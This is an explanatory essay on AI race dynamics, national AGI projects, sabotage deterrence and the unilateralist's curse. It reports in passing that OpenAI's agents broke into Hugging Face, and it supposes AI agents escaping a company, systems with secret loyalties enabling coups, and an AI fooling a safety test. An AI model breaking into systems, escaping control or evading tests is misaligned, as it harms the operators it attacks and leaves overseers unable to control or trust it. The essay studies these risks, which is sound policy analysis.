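Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models after September, as the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") points out. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it first sold shares to the public. It then paused the general release of new frontier models. It also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said the delay had let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

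He called the six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also put their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post critical of his plan. On those figures, Anthropic could lose much of its lead over an American rival by delaying. But if all the American developers delayed together, six weeks would use up only 12 to 23 percent of the lead over China, so the figures support making a slowdown joint more than they support keeping it short.

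Amodei's essay of 30 November also outlined a law that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model in research on its successors. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, but exempted safety work.

How much such a rule slows progress depends on how much better each model is than the last, because researchers can go on using the old one while they wait. If the new model makes research *v* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *w* days costs

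*w*(1 − 1/*v*)

days of progress at the new speed.

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 8 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore hardly affects gradual improvement and matters most in an intelligence explosion, but even then 14 days is short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic would lose control after six more generations of models. He calculates that the rule would delay this by only 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each wait. He wants the company to stop unconditionally, which supporters call SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander, who had argued in 2015 against making AI open, wrote an essay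 against SURA in November.

Gan's model gives some support to each side. In it, a lab that slows down alone reduces the risk, but by much less than a joint slowdown would.

### Did belief or accidents slow them down?

The timing suggests that accidents, more than fear of a fast takeoff, led companies to slow down. People at OpenAI and Anthropic had believed for years that AI might improve itself rapidly, and in that time they founded and expanded companies, and Anthropic dropped a promise to pause. OpenAI paused training in August and September, both times after incidents. In an interview with Homeland Security News Wire, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations lists the attack on Hugging Face first among the causes of the change in opinion, though the article also mentions warnings from the companies' own researchers.

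Anthropic's delay in November is the best evidence that belief in a fast takeoff has made a company slow down. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay. But less than three months earlier, he had named the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for slowing down, so the attack may still have influenced him indirectly. His other reason was a change he thought was already happening. METR's measurements later gave some support to that view, and the same figures could have alarmed someone who had never expected a fast takeoff.

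Comparing the companies doesn't settle the question. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed incidents, slowed some of their training. Google's AI chief supported the call to slow down, yet the company released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. But releases are weak evidence of the pace of training, and Anthropic was releasing models too. OpenAI and Anthropic were also ahead of most rivals, so they could wait with less risk of falling behind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning when it called for a slower race.

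If accidents are the main cause of restraint, developers will hold back only after a failure that people notice, survive and hear about, and they may stop holding back once engineers fix the fault. OpenAI's September pause fits this pattern. In a fast takeoff, there might be no such failure before the decisive one. Anyone relying on accidents to slow developers down would therefore want companies to look for small failures and report them publicly, and would have another reason to oppose secrecy about safety problems.

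If belief is the main cause, developers can slow down before anything goes wrong. But warnings about a takeoff could also persuade more people to race, as they did in 2015. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the result depends on whether a developer fears a rival's victory more than a disaster. The founders of OpenAI wrote mostly about what Google or Hassabis might do with AGI, while Amodei's September essay focuses more on what his industry's own systems might do. The attack on Hugging Face may have slowed developers by shifting their fear from rivals toward their own systems, without changing anyone's forecast of takeoff speed. But Amodei still gives the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as a reason not to stop.

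## Would one national project be safer than many competing ones?

If competition keeps AI companies from slowing down, a government could merge them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and argued that this was the safest option. His argument depends on a fast takeoff. He wrote that regulation might be adequate if AI developed slowly, but he expected an intelligence explosion in which the situation would change every week.

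### What a national project is supposed to provide

Aschenbrenner imagines the leading American labs more or less voluntarily joining the cloud companies and the government in something like a defense contractor. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would fund and oversee the project, and the Senate might have to confirm its senior officials. Private companies would develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

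He thinks security alone almost justifies the project, because no private company can protect its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service. A government could vet and monitor the researchers and physically guard the data centers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up such a project, concludes that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the United States.

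A single project could also choose to slow down, whereas competing labs would first have to agree. In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner writes that a project with a two-year lead over China could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its AI was safe, while one with a two-month lead would have no margin. But a merger removes only the domestic rivals. If the lead over China is 6 to 12 months at most, as Amodei estimates, a six-month pause would use up at least half of it, so the project would have to lengthen its lead before it could slow down much.

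Aschenbrenner's remaining argument is about who should control superintelligence. He compares it to nuclear weapons, which no country lets a company's chief executive control, and he fears that the head of a private lab could use it to overthrow the government. Elected officials at least answer to the courts and Congress, and generals can refuse illegal orders. He is not confident that the government would run the project well, but he trusts startups less.

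The idea reached Congress in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Its two specific measures were multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX rating", which moves a project's orders ahead of others in the defense supply chain. Neither would merge the companies, protect their model weights or reserve any of the lead for safety work, so the plan lacked most of what Aschenbrenner thought would make the race survivable. Regulation was unlikely to make up for these omissions, since the Trump administration and Congress planned little of it, according to Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025).

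### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of those who want to race but argue that these premises are reasons not to race.

The main premise is that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. This requires the AI's capabilities to jump suddenly. If they grew gradually, other states could keep up, or see what was coming and interfere. The AI must also be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent, since otherwise a weaker state could still threaten unacceptable damage.

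The other premise is that governments are rational, put their own survival first, and understand what superintelligence would do. If rival governments did not understand this, they would have no reason to race, so the United States would have no competitors.

On these premises, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and would have a motive to stop the project before it was finished. It could use cyberattacks, or it could strike data centers and chip factories, keeping the attack limited in the hope of avoiding nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman note that advocates of racing have given Chinese planners reason for alarm. Amodei, for instance, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

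The United States could avoid a Chinese attack in three ways, but one is unlikely and the other two weaken the case for racing. The project might stay secret, but that would be hard because it would need vast data centers, huge amounts of electricity and many suppliers. China might not realize what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the Americans would have no lead that let them slow down for safety. Stealing the research would also let China keep up with the project, while preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

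The premises also make losing control of the AI more dangerous, because the AI could overpower every army. They make loss of control more likely too, because the sudden jump in capability that gives the AI this power would leave little time to find out whether the methods that controlled its predecessor still work. The race adds to the risk by pressuring projects to cut safety work.

Kokotajlo also warned that even a controlled superintelligence could let a few people seize power in their own country. A race would require them to build it quickly and in secret, before anyone had worked out how to hold them accountable. The United States might lose its own democracy even if it won a race it had entered to protect democracy from a Chinese dictatorship.

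The argument is strongest against a plan built on a fast takeoff, which expects a sudden, decisive jump. It is weaker against a government that expects gradual progress and wants to stay ahead, or one that takes over the labs only to stop theft. The claim about war is the least certain of the three. A rival government that cares about survival would also fear American retaliation, and it might not risk a nuclear war over a system whose abilities nobody could yet measure.

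### Could an agreement hold instead?

Aschenbrenner's strong reply is that the same premises count against a treaty. If a lead of a few months is decisive, a country could cheat and win before anyone could punish it, as a company could under a pact with its rivals. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when each superpower kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by cheating and building some more. In a world with no warheads, the first to cheat would gain enormously, and an agreement not to build superintelligence would be closer to that case.

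Aschenbrenner would have the United States build up a lead before making China an offer. Once it was clearly going to win, the United States would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs if China abandoned its own project. But China would have the most reason to attack before that offer, and Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes. China would also have to trust the United States to keep a promise it would soon be powerful enough to break.

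Katzke and Futerman answer that states are tempted to cheat only if they want to win the race. If victory would probably mean war, an uncontrollable AI or the end of its own political system, a government would prefer that nobody raced, and would race only because it expected others to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side prefers to cheat whatever the other does.

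How much trust a government needs depends on four payoffs. Let *R* be its payoff if both sides hold back, *T* if it races alone, *P* if both race, and *S* if it holds back while its rival races. Suppose *R* is greater than *T*, and *P* is greater than *S*. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is at least

(*P* − *S*)/((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*))

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the side that holds back alone, which would make holding back best in every case. Their argument needs the 2 and the 0 the other way round.) With these numbers a government should hold back if it sees even an 11 percent chance that its rival will, so inspections could miss a great deal and still be good enough. Other beliefs give very different answers:

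| What the government believes | *R* | *T* | *P* | *S* | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning and losing are both bad | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Winning alone would be almost as good as peace | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Losing would be far worse than a race | 10 | 2 | 1 | −20 | 72% |
| Both of the last two | 10 | 9 | 1 | −20 | 95% |

If a government thinks that winning alone would be better than mutual restraint, no amount of trust in its rivals will persuade it to hold back. Its choice therefore depends heavily on how safe its leaders think their own project is, and people who run such projects tend to judge them favorably. Leaders who believe that a race would probably destroy everyone have little to lose by holding back, because a race between both sides (*P*) is then almost as bad for them as holding back while a rival races (*S*).

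Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows what an agreement would have to achieve. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if they don't. If they consider those two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent would reverse their decision, even though it could not guarantee Chinese compliance.

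Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about checking compliance because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centers, which satellites can see. They admit that checking would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be even harder to detect, because a cheating party could start one in a data center that had been serving ordinary customers until then.

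### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also oppose a Manhattan-style project, but they don't think a treaty would survive without the threat of force. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They fear that leaders in a race would accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than let a rival win. They recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

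Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modeled on the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation, because such projects are easy to sabotage and rivals have strong reasons to do so. It requires no formal agreement, though states do need to recognize that they are in this situation.

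Rivals could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. Next they could openly attack data centers or power plants with cyberweapons, and finally use missiles or threaten targets unrelated to AI. A state could try to protect its data centers by burying them, but construction might take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

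This only works if rivals notice the project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, they write, a decade of development would fit into a year. If a rival took two months to discover this and respond, the project would already have made 20 months of progress at the old rate. Satellite pictures would not help much, because they show where a data center is but not what its computers are doing.

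Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on AI companies is easy, and that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to watch most of them. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. An AI inspector might eventually be able to check whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets, though they call this idea speculative. But spying would become harder if governments secured the labs as well as Aschenbrenner wants, because security that protects the weights from theft also hides a dangerous project from the states that are supposed to deter it.

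Sabotage could also start a war. Unlike a nuclear explosion, a bid for domination through AI is hard to recognize, because nobody has agreed on what a project must do to count as one. A state might attack a harmless project, or mistake a cyberattack on a power plant for the start of a wider assault. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular actions. They also propose building data centers far from cities and improving cyberweapons so that states don't need to use missiles.

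But the safest forms of sabotage may be the worst at deterring anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues like covert attacks partly because they leave few traces and cause little diplomatic damage. However, a developer who blames a failed training run on a software bug will try again. Such attacks can delay a project, but they discourage the developer only if it suspects sabotage. Stealing a rival's weights, which is also on their list, doesn't stop the rival and adds another competitor at the frontier.

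Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last decades. They hope that fear of sabotage will push states toward openness and inspections, which Katzke and Futerman also want. Under both plans, states need time to detect a violation and respond, so both would work much better if takeoff took years rather than weeks.

### Who would control the project?

Merging the competing projects would change the balance of power inside the United States as well as between countries. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* weighs both effects and finds the overall answer very unclear, but tentatively concludes that centralization would be bad because it would concentrate power.

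A single project would end racing between Western companies, but it might make the race with China worse. China could speed up in response, and the American project could move faster by combining several companies' chips. The effect on security is uncertain too. One project would have fewer systems to defend, but Forethought doubts that it would have fewer components, and it could provoke larger and earlier attacks. The government could instead help several companies protect themselves. If that worked, Aschenbrenner's concern about theft would be a reason for the government to provide security, but not to merge the companies.

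Several companies can also limit one another's power, because customers and officials who distrust one can turn to another, which they couldn't do if there were only one project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a fast intelligence explosion in which the first project to build AGI decides what happens to the world next. In that scenario, nobody could force the project's leaders to share their power, though they could choose to.

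*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) explains how a small group might seize a country. Past coups needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many failed because people refused. AI could do the soldiers' and officials' jobs. A leader might openly build AI systems loyal only to himself, someone might build a secret loyalty into systems the whole government uses, or a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves.

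Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command relies partly on generals who refuse illegal orders, but his prediction that AI will transform the military within years weakens it. In a footnote he observes that a chief executive planning a coup would not need his employees' help, because AI would already have replaced most of them. A president with an automated army would likewise not need the help of soldiers. The safeguard would survive only if the AI itself refused illegal orders, even from the people in charge of the project.

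Defenders of centralization can argue that keeping several companies may not disperse power for long. If one company pulls far ahead in a fast takeoff, its chief executive will have the same opportunity to seize power as a president would, with fewer legal limits. Forethought lists this as an open question, and it matters more the faster the expected takeoff. *America's Superintelligence Project* proposes checks to keep any one person from controlling a national project, but leaders in a hurry would be tempted to bypass them.

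One compromise would centralize only pretraining. The central project would be barred from selling services or using the model for its own ends. Private companies would turn the pretrained model into products and compete with one another. This would stop a Western race to train ever larger models without giving one organization control of the whole industry. The arrangement would depend on close monitoring of the central project, because its staff would have the newest model before anyone else.

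People who think AI is likely to escape human control have more reason to accept concentrated power, because a racing industry looks worse to them than an overly powerful government. Yet some of the people most worried about losing control of AI oppose a national project. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI compared several courses governments could take, including a US national project that races to superintelligence and then controls AI development worldwide. They rejected it because the United States could lose control of its own AI, provoke a war or become a lasting tyranny. In MIRI's view, having one careful owner doesn't help if nobody yet knows how to control the AI. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the ability to halt dangerous AI development everywhere.

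### Races against rivals who were not racing

The original Manhattan Project began as a race against a rival that soon dropped out. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* compares it to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In both cases, talented and well-meaning Americans believed they were in a desperate contest with a totalitarian enemy that had decided not to compete.

Physicists who had fled Europe urged the United States to develop an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. Germany decided against a full-scale program in 1942, but the Americans did not know this and continued their own. By late 1944 they had good evidence that Germany would not have a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned this, but almost all his colleagues stayed until the bombs were ready.

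In the late 1950s, American experts thought the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use its lead for blackmail or a surprise attack (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). One of them was Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the RAND Corporation. According to his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, the Soviet Union turned out in 1961 to have four such missiles, against about 40 American ones. It had decided against a large build-up in 1958. Belfield concludes that both American efforts mainly sped up dangerous developments that nobody else was then pursuing at that pace.

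The scientists of 1939 were reasonable to worry, since they could not have known what Germany would decide three years later. Their project went wrong by continuing after the reason for it had gone. A government that starts a national AI project because of China would therefore need to keep checking whether China is racing, and be willing to stop if it isn't. A large secret organization, with careers and budgets that depend on the race, is badly placed to do either.

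Countries have also underestimated their rivals, so two cases of overestimation don't show that it is the usual mistake. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years before American intelligence expected. After the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them but had no system of inspections, and secretly expanded its own program. These mistakes are a stronger argument for better intelligence and verification than for either racing or trust.

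Talk of a race can do harm even when nobody is racing yet. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warned that such language could push governments into a contest, discourage them from talking to one another and make careful work look like weakness. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that after the release of ChatGPT, American policy circles took up the linked ideas that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first to have it would dominate permanently. Combined with existing fears about China, these ideas became a strategy of building AGI first, well before anyone could test whether takeoff would be fast.

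The comparison with the atomic bomb fails in important ways. A bomb either works or doesn't, but CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that AI has no comparable finish line. It expects the country that gains the most to be the one that spreads AI through its factories, schools and armed forces, even if another country has the most advanced model. This is a good objection to racing if AI develops gradually. But if a fast takeoff produced a decisive advantage, having a slightly less advanced model could matter more than years of successful adoption. The comparison also understates the danger, because AI, unlike a bomb, could pursue aims of its own.

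China's position in 2026 is also unlike Germany's in 1942. Chinese companies are competing to build advanced AI, and some give away models that are not far behind the American ones. It is unclear whether the Chinese government is seeking superintelligence in order to dominate. Its "AI Plus" policy of 2025 set targets for the use of AI throughout the economy, which fits the contest that CNAS describes. But that year the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, named superintelligence as his company's goal. Published plans cannot rule out a secret state program, and a government that cared mostly about adoption might change its mind if the United States announced a race for military supremacy.

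The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. After President Trump and President Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called simply an AI dialogue. These arrangements don't limit development or show that either side trusts the other to hold back. But if AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the United States could use the incident channel to explain the accident before China mistook it for an attack.

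## Why do well-meaning actors take drastic steps too often?

In most race models, developers take risks because they fear a rival's victory. But people who all want the same thing can also act too readily. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, whether it happens depends on the person who thinks most highly of it. One person who misjudges a harmful step can therefore take it even if everyone else judges it correctly. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

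Bostrom and colleagues give the start of Britain's atomic bomb project as an example. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who later left Los Alamos, realized that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He assumed that other physicists would notice this too, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues, and the British project followed. Other physicists may have kept the same secret for the same reasons, but one person's change of mind was enough to reveal it. Rotblat later came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat, though Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

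### One mistake is enough

In the model, *N* people each consider a step whose true value to the world is *V*. Nobody knows *V*. Each person's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and each person acts if their estimate is above zero. If the step is harmful and each person has a probability *p* of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each person then acts only if their error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 16 percent. The chance that at least one person acts is about 58 percent with five people and about 82 percent with ten.

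Nobody in this example is selfish or biased toward optimism, since the errors average out to zero. Adding people brings the group's average estimate closer to the truth, but it also raises the highest estimate, and only the highest matters when anyone can act alone. If the five people held a binding majority vote instead, the step would go ahead only if at least three of them made the same mistake, which has about a 3 percent chance of happening.

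One decision-maker takes the harmful step 16 percent of the time, much less often than five who can each act alone but more often than five who vote. Merging AI projects into a single national project would therefore remove the curse, but separate projects would do even better if they could make the most dangerous decisions together.

### Correcting for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Under this principle, someone acting for the common good who knows that others could take the same step should become less willing to take it alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting.

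The most direct way to do this is to share evidence and reasons before anyone acts. If the five people acted on the average of their estimates, they would take the harmful step only about 1 percent of the time. But they may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree after a long discussion. Sometimes telling the others is itself the dangerous step, as it was for Rotblat.

People who can't talk to one another can each demand stronger evidence before acting. My decision to act changes the outcome only if everyone else holds back, and if they do, they probably think less of the step than I do. I should therefore judge the step as though I knew my estimate was the highest. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for acting when the true values of possible steps are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Two people should each act only if their estimate is above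 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. For a step worth −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of the four acts from 50 to 9 percent. A step worth +1 would still go ahead 94 percent of the time.

People may not make this correction unprompted. In an experiment by Holt and Sherman (1994), discussed in *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), buyers made offers for an object to a seller who knew more about its value, so a seller's acceptance was bad news about that value. Buyers who allowed for this would have offered about 3, but the average offer was 3.78. In another version, where ignoring the bad news didn't change the best offer, buyers got it almost exactly right. These buyers wanted a profit, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about people trying to do good.

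The remaining approach is to let the group decide, whatever each member privately believes. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they settled on safety guidelines. Someone who can't organize a vote can imagine one, and act only if they think most of the people able to take the step would approve.

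Existing institutions often correct for the unilateralist's curse already. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising drug that may have side effects. The chemist can safely pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI falls into all three categories.

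### When agreement is misleading or too hard to get

A vote works well only if people make different mistakes. Suppose that part of each person's error is common to all five, perhaps because they have read the same forecasts. For the step worth −1, the chances of going ahead become:

| Share of the error variance that is common to all | One person decides | Any of five can act | Majority of five decides |
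|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 58% | 3% |
| Half | 16% | 41% | 11% |
| All | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic person is closer to the others, but they also make a vote less useful. Discussion can create such errors. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) describes an experiment by Lorenz and co-authors in which people answered factual questions. Groups whose members could see one another's estimates were less accurate, yet their members were more confident. It is therefore better for people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally," as a commenter on the LessWrong essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* put it, and to write down their own judgments before comparing them.

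The essay itself objects that conformity can silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg, the nuclear planner from RAND, later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record showing how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so if he had followed an imaginary vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, such as the American public. That answer is reasonable, but it gives a person considering action a lot of freedom to choose voters who agree.

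"The Unilateralist's Curse" also concedes that following its principle of conformity might not have made history go better overall. Loyalty and fear of punishment already discourage people from acting alone, and the curse may have partly offset this. But the paper suggests that people probably remember the rebels who turned out to be right better than the ones who did damage.

The bias reverses when any one person can block a step. If a step is worth +1, one person approves of it 84 percent of the time, but all five approve only 42 percent of the time. A majority would approve 97 percent of the time. *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse* applies this to censorship. If any member of a review panel can stop a publication, the most pessimistic reviewer decides whether it appears.

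A pause in AI development has the same weakness if it works only when every developer joins. Even if all five leading developers cared only about the common good, one of them would probably misjudge a worthwhile pause and ruin it by refusing to join. Requiring everyone's consent can therefore lead to excessive caution when the proposal is to act, and to reckless development when the proposal is to stop. *The Superiority of Majority Rules with Veto Power* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) finds that groups that want to keep a veto do better by combining it with a majority vote than by using the usual unanimity rules.

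### What expecting a takeoff changes

The microbiologists took more than half a year after their moratorium to agree on guidelines. They could wait that long because they had stopped the research and nobody expected a rival to transform the world in the meantime. Developers who expect a takeoff to last a few months may decide that they can't wait for a conference.

Hurried judgments are also likely to be worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that policymakers in a crisis may have to decide under time pressure while coping with floods of AI-generated data. If haste doubles the standard deviation of the errors, the chance that at least one of five people takes the step worth −1 rises from 58 to 84 percent. A majority vote still helps, but the chance that it approves the step rises from 3 to 17 percent.

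Secrecy makes each remedy harder to use. A developer that hides its work can't ask its rivals whether they have considered the same step and rejected it. It also doesn't know how many of them could take the step, so it can't tell how far to raise its threshold for acting. For example, if it discovers a dangerous way to speed up AI research, it may conclude that its rivals have missed the idea when several have found it and decided not to use it.

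Some drastic steps can't be undone. Unlike a bad product, model weights can't be recalled once strangers have copied them. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and complex facilities even after the knowledge of how to build them has spread.

The number of people who could take drastic steps is probably growing as well. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) counts companies, universities, governments and open-source communities among the many independent groups developing AI. But the number depends on the step. Only a few companies might be able to use their AI to stop all the others, while thousands of employees might be able to leak a secret. A national project would reduce the number of developers, but it would still have a large staff.

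Finally, people who believe a takeoff is imminent may think waiting is fatal. Suppose five people share this belief, but it is false and makes the step look better by 1 than it is. Each then has a 50 percent chance of wanting to take the step. At least one of them wants to 97 percent of the time, and a majority approves it half the time. A vote gives little protection because all five are wrong in the same way. If they disagree about how soon the takeoff will come, the most alarmed person will tend to be the one who acts, much as Rotblat acted when he came to fear a German bomb.

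If waiting really is fatal, as defenders of drastic action can argue, then the step's value isn't −1, and extra caution could be disastrous. But the person who acts must then be right about both the takeoff and the step. Forecasters who have studied the same evidence disagree widely about takeoff speed, so anyone who is sure that only weeks remain should ask why others aren't before acting.

People who fear they won't have time to deliberate can agree on a procedure beforehand. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an introduction on the EA Forum, suggests that the people able to take a step should promise in advance to discuss it, vote, and obey the majority. In a fast takeoff, they would still need to meet quickly and trust one another to keep the promise.

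### Publishing a dangerous result

Biologists have faced this problem repeatedly. In 2016, a team at the University of Alberta made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the team wanted to show that this was possible, as a step toward a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that publishing the work would help someone recreate smallpox. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether the experiment was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist in a hundred goes ahead with research that the others rightly leave alone. If each of a hundred scientists independently had a 1 percent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one would make it would be about 63 percent.

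However, *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* argues that the experiment revealed little, because scientists already assumed they had this ability. The curse doesn't settle this dispute, because it shows only that people will publish too many harmful results, not that a particular result is harmful.

Keeping a result secret can do harm too. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralize, and they withheld its genetic sequence. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that this severely limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. Wider access might have corrected the mistake sooner.

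An AI researcher who finds a much faster way for AI to improve itself is in a similar position to the horsepox team, because publishing the method could help every careless developer at once. A researcher who finds that an AI can fool a widely used safety test is closer to the botulinum case, because other developers may be relying on that test. Lewis, Millett and their co-authors recommend disclosing dangerous information in the way that most favors defenders over attackers, which in the second case would mean warning those developers first.

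### Leaking a developer's secrets

An employee who thinks a takeoff has begun inside their company may consider leaking what they know. The case for restraint is clear for the weights of the company's best model, because anyone with access could leak them after misjudging the situation once. Even strong critics of secrecy want companies to guard these weights.

Revealing a hidden safety problem is different, because employees already have strong reasons to keep quiet. Suppose five employees know about a problem, and disclosing it would be worth +1 to the world. If each fears for their job and will speak only if the benefit looks greater than 2, there is a 42 percent chance that nobody speaks. If each then raises the bar by another 1 to guard against the curse, that chance rises to 89 percent. Bostrom and colleagues warn that their principle can make matters worse where people are already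 too reluctant to act alone.

Employees can sometimes warn the public without revealing secrets. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes one insider who believed Anthropic was trying its best but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A warning this general does little to help rivals, but outsiders can't check much of it, so an employee who has found a specific fault may need to show someone the evidence.

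Whistleblower protections such as those in California's SB 53 make speaking up less drastic. An employee who can safely report to an official doesn't have to choose between staying silent and going public. The official can ask the company for its side and compare the report with others before deciding what the public should know. In a fast takeoff, this review would be useful only if the agency had people who could understand the evidence and act on it within days.

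## Should the first developer use its AI to stop all the others?

Some people who expect a fast takeoff think that the first developer with a very powerful AI it can control should use it to stop everyone else from building one. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls such a step a pivotal act. If it worked, it would end the race, but it would also let one organization decide the matter for the whole world, which makes it an extreme case of the unilateralist's curse.

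### Why one AI might have to stop the rest

Yudkowsky's *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, uses the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He kept the definition strict to prevent people from stretching it to cover work that helps only a little. Curing cancer would not count, because the danger from AI would remain. An AI that copied the brains of fifty researchers and ran the copies at 10,000 times human speed would meet the definition. The copies could do a century of AI safety work in under four days, though they might still fail.

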